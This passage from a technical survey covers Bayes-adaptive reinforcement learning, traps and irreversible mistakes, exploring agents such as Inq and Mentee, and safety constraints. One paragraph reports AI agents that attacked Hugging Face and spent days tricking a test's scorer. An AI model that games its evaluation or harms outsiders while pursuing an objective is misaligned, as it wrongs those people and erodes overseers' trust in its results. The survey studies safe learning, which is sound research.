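where $\xi$ measures the strength of the prior. If $c$ is always 1, this is an ordinary average of the rewards in which the prior counts as $\xi$ extra observations, much like the counts in a Beta distribution. The order of the observations makes no difference, so the method can also learn from stored data in random order. The update is exact for the linear model, but the belief can still be wrong if the features don't describe a new environment well.

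On three tasks with simulated running robots, the method, GLiBRL, needed only a tenth of the training steps to match or beat RL², VariBAD and a third method. Part of the gain may come from the more data-efficient algorithm it used to train its policy. PEARL, an earlier method that used the same algorithm, is a fairer comparison, and GLiBRL's results were up to 1.8 times as good as PEARL's. On MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate after training on either 10 or 45 tasks. With 10 training tasks, however, the older method MAML had a slightly better average rank across tasks, 2.25 against 2.50.

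GLiBRL's policy receives only the average coefficients and not the uncertainty around them, so it has no measure of how much there is still to learn. You and Kurniawati report that giving the policy the uncertainty too made training very unstable, and they leave this problem to future work.

### The path to the Adaptive Agent

Hoppmann and Scholz trace the development from MAML and RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which applies memory-based meta-reinforcement learning at a much larger scale. They discuss techniques behind it, including distillation, in which a network learns from another that is already trained, and automated curriculum learning, in which an algorithm selects the training tasks as the agent improves.

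A curriculum complicates the Bayesian interpretation because the trained policy reflects the tasks the curriculum selected. If the curriculum leaves out slopes that are too easy or too hard to teach the rover anything, the network trains on fewer extreme slopes than the designer's distribution contains. Estimating the agent's effective prior would require a record of how often each kind of task was used, and even that would be only a rough guide, because the mixture changes during training.

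Hoppmann and Scholz also observe that large general-purpose models increasingly adapt in ways that researchers previously had to train for deliberately. They argue that it is hard to tell how much of this adaptation is genuine meta-learning without precise measures.

### Reasoning as a search among possible answers

A language model working on a maths problem knows what its actions do, since each one adds a passage to the text so far. What it doesn't know is which final answer will earn the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, treat this as a BAMDP. For each problem, the model generates several candidate answers, and each candidate defines an MDP in which that answer is correct. The belief is a set of weights on these candidates:

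$$p(M \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(M \mid s_{0:t}) \prod_{k<t} \exp\big(-\beta\,|r_k - r_M(s_k,a_k)|\big)$$

The first factor is the model's probability of giving that answer after its reasoning so far. The product lowers the weight of any candidate whose predicted rewards differ from those received, and $\beta$ determines by how much. The training algorithm, BARL, averages the value of each reasoning step over these weights. It is meant to teach the model to abandon an approach that seemed likely to work but isn't making progress, and to go back and try another.

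Zhang and colleagues prove that such a policy can earn exponentially more reward than the best policy that doesn't adapt. In their example, the correct answer is equally likely to be at any of the $2^{d-1}$ endpoints of a branching tree. A fixed policy reaches one endpoint and succeeds with probability $1/2^{d-1}$. The adaptive policy tries endpoints one at a time until it gets the reward, so it always succeeds, but it needs exponentially many attempts. With 1,024 possible answers, it needs about 500 on average. The result also depends on a reward that shows whether each attempt was right. A deployed model gets no such reward and has to estimate its progress from its own text.

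The experiments used models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. In a synthetic task, the model had to repeat a given symbol exactly three times and was tested on symbols that hadn't appeared in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training solutions, while BARL found the right behaviour for the new symbols. On maths problems, BARL needed up to 50% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) than GRPO, a widely used training method, and up to 39% fewer than a method that rewards progress towards the correct answer. How often a model went back over its reasoning was not strongly correlated with its performance. Zhang and colleagues attribute BARL's advantage to more useful exploration, but shorter answers alone are not evidence that the model has learned anything like the belief in the equation.

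### Deciding which questions to practise on

GRPO makes a model answer each training question several times and compares the results. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a BAMDP to decide which question should get the next attempt. The belief about the model's probability of answering each question correctly starts at Beta(1,1). The main version of the objective maximizes the lowest reward variance among the questions. One right and one wrong answer already give the maximum variance of 0.25, so the remaining attempts can go to other questions.

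Unlike the other methods in this section, this one computes the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. Value iteration runs once before training and stores the best choice for every set of counts in a table. The table grows quickly with the number of questions and attempts. It has about 490,000 entries for four questions and 16 attempts in total, and about $2 \times 10^{16}$ for eight questions and 64 attempts. Exploiting the symmetry between questions would shrink the table, but exact planning is still only practical for small groups.

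AdaRoll-GRPO improved final accuracy in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, four datasets and three versions of GRPO. With standard GRPO, one 8-billion-parameter model went from 42.6% to 48.6% on a set of maths problems, while a smaller model on an easier set gained only 0.15 points. The largest gain, from 66.5% to 77.6%, was on a commonsense test. Judging by the reported percentages, that test had about 170 questions, so the gain amounts to 19 more correct answers. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose their main objective by comparing accuracy on the test questions, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new data.

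The uniform prior doesn't fit the data very well. It implies that one question in eight (12.5%) should need at least eight attempts to get a first correct answer, but for one of the models, more than 28% of the maths problems did. Basing the prior on earlier training rounds might therefore improve the allocation of attempts, although in this application a poor prior only wastes computing time.

### Dangers missing from the training distribution

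For an agent that acts in the world, a poor prior can be more serious. If no training environment contains a gully, gullies have a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. A trained network doesn't strictly follow this rule when it meets something new. Training rewards behaviour only on histories that occur in training, so after a history that could never have occurred there, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Before the first sign of a gully, however, the history looks like one from training, and the rover climbs as though gullies didn't exist.

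Training can also omit a danger by chance. If one environment in 100,000 contains a trap and the network trains on 20,000 environments, there is an 82% probability that none of them contains a trap. The network's average training return would not reveal the omission.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) focuses on the objective. It points out that a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral towards ambiguity, meaning that it acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. With one pull left, for example, it is indifferent between a machine with the belief Beta(1,1) and one with Beta(50,50), whereas many people would prefer the machine they know more about. The paper changes the training procedure to produce agents that respond to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, and confirms the change in simple decision-making experiments. Such an agent could be more careful in unfamiliar situations, but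 it would still need some sign that a situation is unfamiliar before it takes a dangerous action.

Trained agents can generalise poorly to new tasks. Soufi Enavati and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which leading methods struggled with unfamiliar robot-arm tasks after training on 10 or 45 others. You and Kurniawati report from the same work that PEARL succeeded less than 3% of the time in the 10-task version after 100 million training steps. These figures measure whether the arm completes a new task, not whether it avoids a hazard it has never encountered. A more direct test of hazard avoidance would be to train one group of networks on slopes without gullies and another on a mix of slopes with and without them, then count how often each group falls into a gully.

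The simplest remedy is to include a danger in training more often than the designer expects it to occur. Suppose the designer thinks that 1% of new routes are unsound but makes 5% unsound in training. The Bayes-optimal policy for the training distribution then inspects every new route. These inspections lower the expected return from 99 to 98.6 if the 1% estimate was right, but raise it from 70 to 87 if the true figure is 30%. This remedy only works for dangers that the designer has thought of and can simulate.

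## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of guarantees to learn

A designer cannot list every danger in advance, so a learner's prior will always leave something out. The best-known guarantees stronger than Bayes optimality are sublinear regret and asymptotic optimality, which apply in each possible environment and not only on average over the prior, but neither solves this problem. No learner can guarantee sublinear regret if the environment may contain traps, and a learner that achieves asymptotic optimality in every computable environment has to explore so much that it will probably destroy itself.

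### Two environments that defeat every learner

Regret is the reward a learner loses because it didn't know the environment from the start. Over $T$ steps in environment $M$, the regret of policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_M(\pi,T) = \max_{\pi'} J_M(\pi',T) - J_M(\pi,T)$$

where $J_M(\pi,T)$ is the expected total of the first $T$ rewards, without discounting. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the learner has lost 100 points after 10,000 steps and 1,000 points after a million, so its average loss has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001 per step.

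*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a pair of environments that rule out a general guarantee to learn. In one, action $a$ earns 1 point at every step, while action $b$ earns nothing and traps the learner where it can never earn anything again. In the other, the two actions swap roles. If a learner starts with $a$ with probability $x$, its regret over $T$ steps is at least $(1-x)T$ in the environment where $a$ is right and at least $xT$ in the one where $b$ is right. These add up to $T$, so in one of the environments the regret is at least $T/2$. No algorithm can avoid this, because the learner has no data before its first action and can't use the data it gets from a wrong one.

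Bayes optimality is still achievable because it is a weaker requirement. With equal weights on the two environments, no policy has an expected total above $T/2$. The Bayes-optimal learner reaches this maximum by picking either action and sticking to it, but it fails completely in one of the environments.

Most regret guarantees avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming either that the learner can recover from any mistake or that it is reset at the start of each episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that driving well later cannot make up for a crash. Kosoy argues that algorithms with such guarantees for wide enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

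### Becoming optimal from wherever one stands

Another way to avoid the problem is to forgive past mistakes and ask only that the learner eventually does as well as it still can. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of this in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, and scale values so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment $M$ in the class, with probability 1,

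$$V^*_M(h_t) - V^\pi_M(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

A learner is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Suppose one slot machine pays with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, and a learner plays the worse machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It plays that machine only 20 times in the first million steps. It meets the weak condition but not the strong one, because the gap reappears each time it returns to the worse machine.

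Both definitions compare the learner with the best policy from $h_t$ onwards, so a trapped learner satisfies them, as it does the PAC-MDP guarantee. For a traveller on an unsound route, the learner's value and the best policy's value are both 0, so there is no gap. Regret instead compares the traveller with one who took the known route at the outset, and it keeps growing at every step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a learner could even meet the weak condition by steering into traps, where the best policy is simple.

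For some time it was unclear whether any learner could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program can simulate. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can be, and Leike and Hutter still listed the property as impossible in 2015. Cohen, Catt and Hutter then achieved it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) with a randomised agent called Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more. Inq needs a bounded horizon, which ordinary discounting provides. Randomness helps because a learner that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores ever more rarely but never stops for good, averaging about 7 explorations in the first thousand steps and 14 in the first million.

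### Why such a learner tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the same three researchers (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) then examined how this much exploration affects the agent. Their main theorem has two premises.

The learner must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including strange ones such as a slope that behaves normally for the first 40 climbs and gives the maximum reward forever after the 41st. Some environment of this sort is always consistent with what the learner has seen so far.

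The other premise, the No Heaven assumption, is that the true environment never offers a value approaching 1, which would mean nearly the maximum reward for almost all of the learner's horizon. The environment can still give individual maximum rewards, even infinitely many. The proof needs the assumption because a learner already getting nearly the maximum reward could stop exploring and lose almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues note that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the assumption.

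From these premises they prove that the learner must "try everything". Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal rover climbs exactly 40 times and then stays at camp forever. The strange slope gives the maximum reward after the 41st climb, but the rover never makes that climb, so it sees and does the same things there as on the true slope. On the strange slope it is therefore always one climb away from a value of 1, while its own value stays clearly below 1, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The argument works for any number of climbs, so the rover must keep climbing forever. It also works for any fixed-length plan that a computer could carry out, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

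An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$. A learner that tries everything carries out this plan again and again. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal learners, covering only situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

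If 5% of climbs end in the gully, a rover that keeps climbing has a 99.4% chance of falling in within 100 climbs. It climbs even when it is practically certain that camp is better, because it still can't rule out the strange slopes.

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed. They leave open what counts as destruction, which could mean, for example, that all later rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The result is that either the agent is destroyed or, from some point on, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the latter outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways of coming to harm. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It also doesn't suit the rover if the gully is fenced off, since the fence would make falling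 in inaccessible without restricting the rover much. The theorem also doesn't limit how long either outcome takes, so an agent that explores rarely could last a long time.

### How the Bayes-optimal agent escapes

The theorem doesn't cover a learner that gives up exploring. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments that gives environment $M$ a weight of about $2^{-K(M)}$, where $K(M)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $M$. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Bayes optimality under this prior is the exact sense in which AIXI is optimal.

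Hutter conjectured that AIXI was also weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this for every fixed prior. The proof's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, much as the Bayes-optimal learner can settle on the worse of two slot machines.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The familiar action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, or else it never pays. The prior puts 1/2 on "never", 1/4 on "from the start", and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the unknown action at once is worth at least

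$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.59$$

against 0.5 for never trying it, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores early on. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. One more attempt is then worth at most 0.46, and the agent never makes it. If the unknown action starts paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually find the better action, but it would also have kept testing an action that led to a trap.

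Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. But a learner that the theorem does not cover is not necessarily safe. When it cannot inspect the new route, the Bayes-optimal traveller accepts a 39% chance of the trap to gain one point in expected return.

### How much the agent learns depends on the prior

Leike and Hutter show how far a prior can distort a Bayes-optimal agent's behaviour. They start with an ordinary prior $\xi$ over all computable environments and any computable policy $\pi$, however poor. They then add a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment weight $1/2$ and $\xi$ weight $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that deviating from $\pi$ leads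 to hell.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes their weights. Deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every environment that isn't hell. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 1% of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. A rover with a dogmatic prior in favour of sampling soil would never climb, and no soil sample would count as evidence against its belief that the slope is dangerous. In another of their examples, the agent has to predict a sequence of bits but follows a policy that gets only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

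If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy is the only optimal policy under some prior of this kind. We can therefore predict almost nothing about an agent's behavior from knowing that it is Bayes-optimal for some prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter draw a similar conclusion about the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward under such a prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum under a suitable prior.

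Leike and Hutter consider their dogmatic priors unnatural, but it is hard to exclude such priors by a general rule. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, so one might require a language that can run ordinary programs with little extra code. This would not exclude the dogmatic prior, because its language needs only about 7 extra bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. One could also limit the extra code an ordinary language needs to run programs written in the other language, but any such rule relies on someone choosing which language counts as ordinary.

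Leike and Hutter also note that a Bayes-optimal agent's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the truth, although its estimates for actions it avoids may not. In ergodic MDPs, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the agent also becomes increasingly far-sighted. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that outside such special cases, the agent keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely.

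A designer can make an agent depend less on its prior by adding exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, recommends Thompson sampling, which is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem then applies to the agent again. Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp, another agent with added exploration, can keep its guarantee only by taking actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

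### Do realistic agents face this choice?

Real agents can know more than the theorem allows. People are confident that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, and an agent with this knowledge in its prior has far fewer things to try. This limits the theorem's scope, because the proof fails for a learner that isn't required to do well on the strange slopes. However, most dangerous uncertainty is much less far-fetched than a change in the laws of physics. Even an agent with a sensible prior may have good reason to think that an untested route is valuable and also that it could be fatal, and it then has to forgo the knowledge or risk disaster. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

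Another objection is that some exploration is harmless. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish doesn't know whether they will like it but is quite sure that it won't seriously harm them. A rover could likewise restrict its experiments to places where, according to its model, the reward is uncertain but lasting harm is very unlikely. This policy seems sensible, and much everyday learning works this way, but the agent must already know which unknowns are harmless because it can't safely find out by trial and error.

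People get much of that knowledge from others. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that it may break an arm but not its neck, until it can judge which risks are too great. A guide can also help a Bayes-optimal agent. The agent balances learning against danger as well as its prior allows, but a bad prior can lead it to take too much or too little risk, and a guide can make learning less dangerous.

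### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee keeps a belief about the environment and another about the mentor's policy. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward under its current belief. After history $h$, it defers to the mentor with probability

$$\beta(h) = \sum_{m \ge 1} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\, V_{m,k}(h)\Big\}$$

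Here $V_{m,k}(h)$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, measured by how far its beliefs would move. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily it asks for help. The fractions sum to 1 over all $m$ and $k$, so $\beta$ is at most 1. Including earlier starting points gives Mentee some chance of completing a long stretch of mentoring.

Cohen and colleagues prove that $\beta$ goes to zero with probability 1, because Mentee's prior has finite entropy and so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. They also prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results require that the prior includes the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that Mentee's horizon is bounded.

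Neither result guarantees that Mentee avoids traps. Mentee is as safe as the mentor when exploring, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalise badly and enter a trap when exploiting. The comparison with the mentor also starts from Mentee's current position, as in asymptotic optimality, so a Mentee already in a trap would still satisfy the guarantee.

In the experiment, agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave 1 point with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trapped agent lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. The other learners explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

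Cohen and colleagues didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, a comparison that would show what the mentor adds. Their prior made every cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An agent that could find out what a cell held only by entering it would face at least a 25% chance of losing 30 points per step forever, for a gain of at most 0.75 per step. It would probably stay where it was and score nothing. Mentee learns from the mentor's path which cells are safe.

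### Delegation with a regret bound

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee in a much smaller class of environments. At each step the agent either acts for itself or delegates to an advisor, and it observes what the advisor does and what happens next. In the pair of mirror-image environments, if the advisor always avoids the trap, the agent can identify which environment it is in after one delegation, from the advisor's choice of $a$ or $b$.

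The theorem assumes a finite number $N$ of hypotheses, each specifying the environment and the advisor's policy. The environments are MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. It can otherwise be quite poor. For example, in an ordinary bandit, where no action destroys long-run value, an advisor that picks machines at random qualifies if $\epsilon$ is small enough.

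The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling with a safety check. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. The algorithm also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and the regret bound accounts for the small risk of dropping the true one.

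Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon. Kosoy proves that regret, measured with discounted rewards, grows at most like $H^{3/4}$, and that the number of delegations grows roughly like $H^{1/4}$. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long therefore cuts the bound on regret per step to a tenth and increases the number of delegations about tenfold. This is true regret, measured from the start, so if an agent fell into a trap early, its regret would include everything it lost afterwards.

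The bound has practical limits. It grows faster than $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 makes it more than a thousand times as large. The designer must also set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor in advance. The most important assumption is that the advisor is safe, because the agent treats everything the advisor might do as harmless.

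### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Requiring finite lists of states and hypotheses is a serious restriction, since an agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) posed the open problem of whether an agent with only one attempt can keep both its regret and its requests for help sublinear when some actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues show that it can, even with infinitely many states.

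Their agent learns from the mentor's actions which action to propose in each state. It follows its proposal if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks the mentor. This depends on an assumption they call local generalisation, which is that what the mentor would do in one state must be nearly as good in a similar state. For example, a climb that is safe on a slope of 30 degrees should be almost as safe at 31.

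Plaut and colleagues define regret relative to the mentor, who starts in the same state but then follows its own path. An agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids therefore pays for it at every later step. If $n$ numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of requests grow at most roughly like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

With two numbers and a million steps, this comes to 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten numbers it is about 530,000, so the agent might ask for help on more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must measure the similarity of states perfectly, which means always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and no one knows how to do that reliably. Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor, but this agent is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance.

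## Does a Bayes-optimal agent need a safety constraint?

The agents that Kosoy and Plaut and colleagues designed can stay out of traps because an advisor or mentor already knows which actions are safe. Without one, a designer can still impose a safety constraint, a condition that the agent's policy must satisfy even if this means giving up reward. For a Bayes-optimal agent, however, there is a simple argument that a constraint can't help. A constraint only removes policies from the set the agent can choose from, and the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest expected return of them all. The argument needs four premises:

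1. The reward counts every harm, at its proper weight.
2. The prior is sound, so the agent's probabilities are ones the designer would accept.
3. The agent computes the Bayes-optimal policy exactly.
4. Expected return is the right attitude to risk.

If all four premises hold, a constraint either changes nothing or makes the agent worse by the designer's own standard. The argument seems valid, so a designer who wants a constraint has to reject at least one premise.

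### What a constraint costs

Let $J(\pi) = \sum_M p(M)\,J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the prior, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. Then

$$\text{cost of safety} = \max_{\pi} J(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{C}} J(\pi)$$

The cost is never negative, and it is zero if a Bayes-optimal policy already satisfies the constraint.

The traveller has a known route worth 60 and an untried route that is worth 100 if it is sound and is a trap with probability $q$. Suppose $q = 0.1$ and the designer allows at most a 0.01 chance of the trap. If the traveller can't inspect the new route, the Bayes-optimal policy is to take it, for an expected return of 90. Under the limit, the traveller must take the known route instead, so the cost of safety is 30, a third of the unconstrained return. If the traveller can inspect the new route first, the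 cost of safety is zero, because the Bayes-optimal policy inspects anyway and never enters the trap.

With a reliable one-step inspection, even a ban on all risk lowers the traveller's expected return by at most one point. The loss is $1 - 60.4q$ points when $q$ is below about 0.017, where the traveller would otherwise skip the inspection, and zero at higher values of $q$. In this example, the loss depends much more on whether the traveller can inspect safely than on how strict the limit is.

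### Harms the reward leaves out

The formula relies on the designer's reward function. Suppose falling into the trap also destroys equipment worth 3,900 points, and the reward function omits this loss. At $q = 0.1$ the new route is then actually worth 90 − 390 = −300 points. Without an inspection, the limit appears to lower the expected reward by 30 points, but it raises it by 360 once the equipment is counted.

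Real objectives sometimes leave out harms. In July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while pursuing an objective that apparently did not penalise harm to outsiders. An August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had worked for days to trick a test's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

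A defender of the premise can reply that anyone able to write down a constraint must know what harm it is meant to prevent, and could put that harm in the reward instead. If destruction carries a penalty of $L$ points, the new route is worth $100(1-q) - Lq$, so the traveller takes it only if

$$q \le \frac{40}{100 + L}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is 0.4. A penalty of 1,000 lowers it to 0.036, and a penalty of 3,900 lowers it to 0.01. A large enough penalty makes the traveller as cautious as the designer likes, so no constraint is needed.

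The difficulty is choosing $L$. Few people could say whether losing a rover is worth 1,000 points or 3,900, though many could say what chance of losing it they would accept. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) observe in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, and that stating limits is often considerably simpler. This is a good practical reason to use a limit. But an expected-cost limit needs a cost signal, and a designer who forgot a harm when writing the reward will probably forget it there too. For unforeseen harms, the designer needs a constraint that doesn't rely on a list of harms, such as one that keeps the agent's mistakes recoverable.

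### Errors in the prior

A safety constraint that depends on the agent's prior can fail when the prior is wrong. A traveller that believes $q$ is 0.01 when it is actually 0.3 takes the new route without inspecting. A limit of 0.01 on the chance of the trap wouldn't stop the traveller if it checks the limit against its own belief, because it would calculate that the route is within the limit.

A rule that ignores the traveller's belief does better. Making the traveller inspect every untried route has the same effect as overstating the danger in training. It loses 0.4 points if the estimate is right and gains 17 if the estimate is wrong in this way, so the rule is worth imposing if the designer thinks there is more than about a 2.3% chance of that error.

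But a designer with such doubts could put them in the prior. Giving 5% probability to a $q$ of 0.3 and 95% to a $q$ of 0.01 raises the mean of $q$ to 0.0245. The Bayes-optimal traveller starts to inspect at 0.017, so it would inspect without being told to. This reply is strong when the designer can say what might be wrong with the prior, and weaker when the prior leaves out something the designer can't describe. In that case a blunt rule such as "inspect first" may still help, because the designer doesn't have to know what the inspection will find.

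### Planners that make mistakes

Practical planners for large problems only approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. In *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Kim and Poupart extend the BEETLE planner to handle a limit on expected cost. They left out the version of the Chain problem in which all transitions are unknown, because even the original BEETLE had not learned a near-optimal policy there.

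With an inexact planner, a constraint can raise the expected return even if the reward and the prior are perfect. In the earlier example of a 0.001 chance of losing 100,000 points, a search with 500 simulations misses the danger 61% of the time. If the agent always takes the new route when the search misses the danger, its average return is about 24, because that route is worth about zero. A rule against untried routes would raise the average to 60.

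However, the constraint has to work independently of the faulty search. A planner that never samples an unsound route will estimate the risk as zero and treat any limit as satisfied. Reading the 0.001 directly from the belief would avoid this error, but that is possible only when an action's risk is simple to calculate. Constraints can also make planning harder. Kim and colleagues found that tighter limits generally increased running times, because the planner had to combine two plans at more of the beliefs it considered.

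The designer has to deploy the planner available now, even if it is a bad one. A defender of the premise would say that the remedy is a better planner, and that may be true in the long run.

### Accepting a 39% chance of ruin

Without an inspection, the traveller accepts a 39% chance of the trap to raise its expected return from 60 to 61. Many people would refuse this gamble, which seems to show that expected return is the wrong objective.

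The standard defence starts from a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, that person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility, a number that measures how much they want each outcome. On this view, someone who refuses the gamble is still maximising an expectation but doesn't value the outcomes at 0, 60 and 100. If the trap stays at 0 and a sound new route at 100, a person who would accept at most a 10% chance of the trap values the known route at 90, and one who would accept at most 1% values it at 99. Penalties of 300 and 3,900 produce the same preferences. On this view, the designer should therefore correct the reward and still maximise its expected value.

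This argument is convincing for one person making decisions for themselves, but less so when the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who collect the reward. A regulator who forbids more than a 1% chance of a disaster may want the operator to stay within that limit even when profits are unusually high, but an expected-utility maximiser would exceed it for a large enough profit.

Averages can also mislead an operator with many agents. If a thousand travellers face a thousand independent routes with $q = 0.39$, their mean return will almost certainly be close to 61. If they all face the same route, there is a 39% chance that all of them are lost. The expected return is the same in both cases, so a designer who prefers independent routes has to express that preference in the objective or a constraint.

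The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify exactly what a person's goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than to confirm or refute it.

### Turning a limit into a price

A limit on expected cost usually amounts to a penalty, so the choice between the two matters less than it seems. Suppose the agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under the prior. For the traveller, entering the trap has a cost of 1, so $C(\pi)$ is the probability of entering the trap. The designer wants the policy that maximizes $J(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le c$.

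Lagrangian duality replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,C(\pi) - c\,]$$

The term $\lambda c$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy for a given $\lambda$ is the Bayes-optimal policy for reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. An ordinary BAMDP planner can search for this policy.

For any price of zero or more, the maximum of this expression is at least the best return within the limit, because a policy that stays within the limit loses nothing from the second term. The lowest of these maxima is the tightest such bound:

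$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\, \big(J(\pi) - \lambda[C(\pi)-c]\big) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi:\,C(\pi)\le c} J(\pi)$$

The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. If this gap is zero and some penalty attains the minimum, the best policy within the limit is also Bayes-optimal for the reward minus that penalty.

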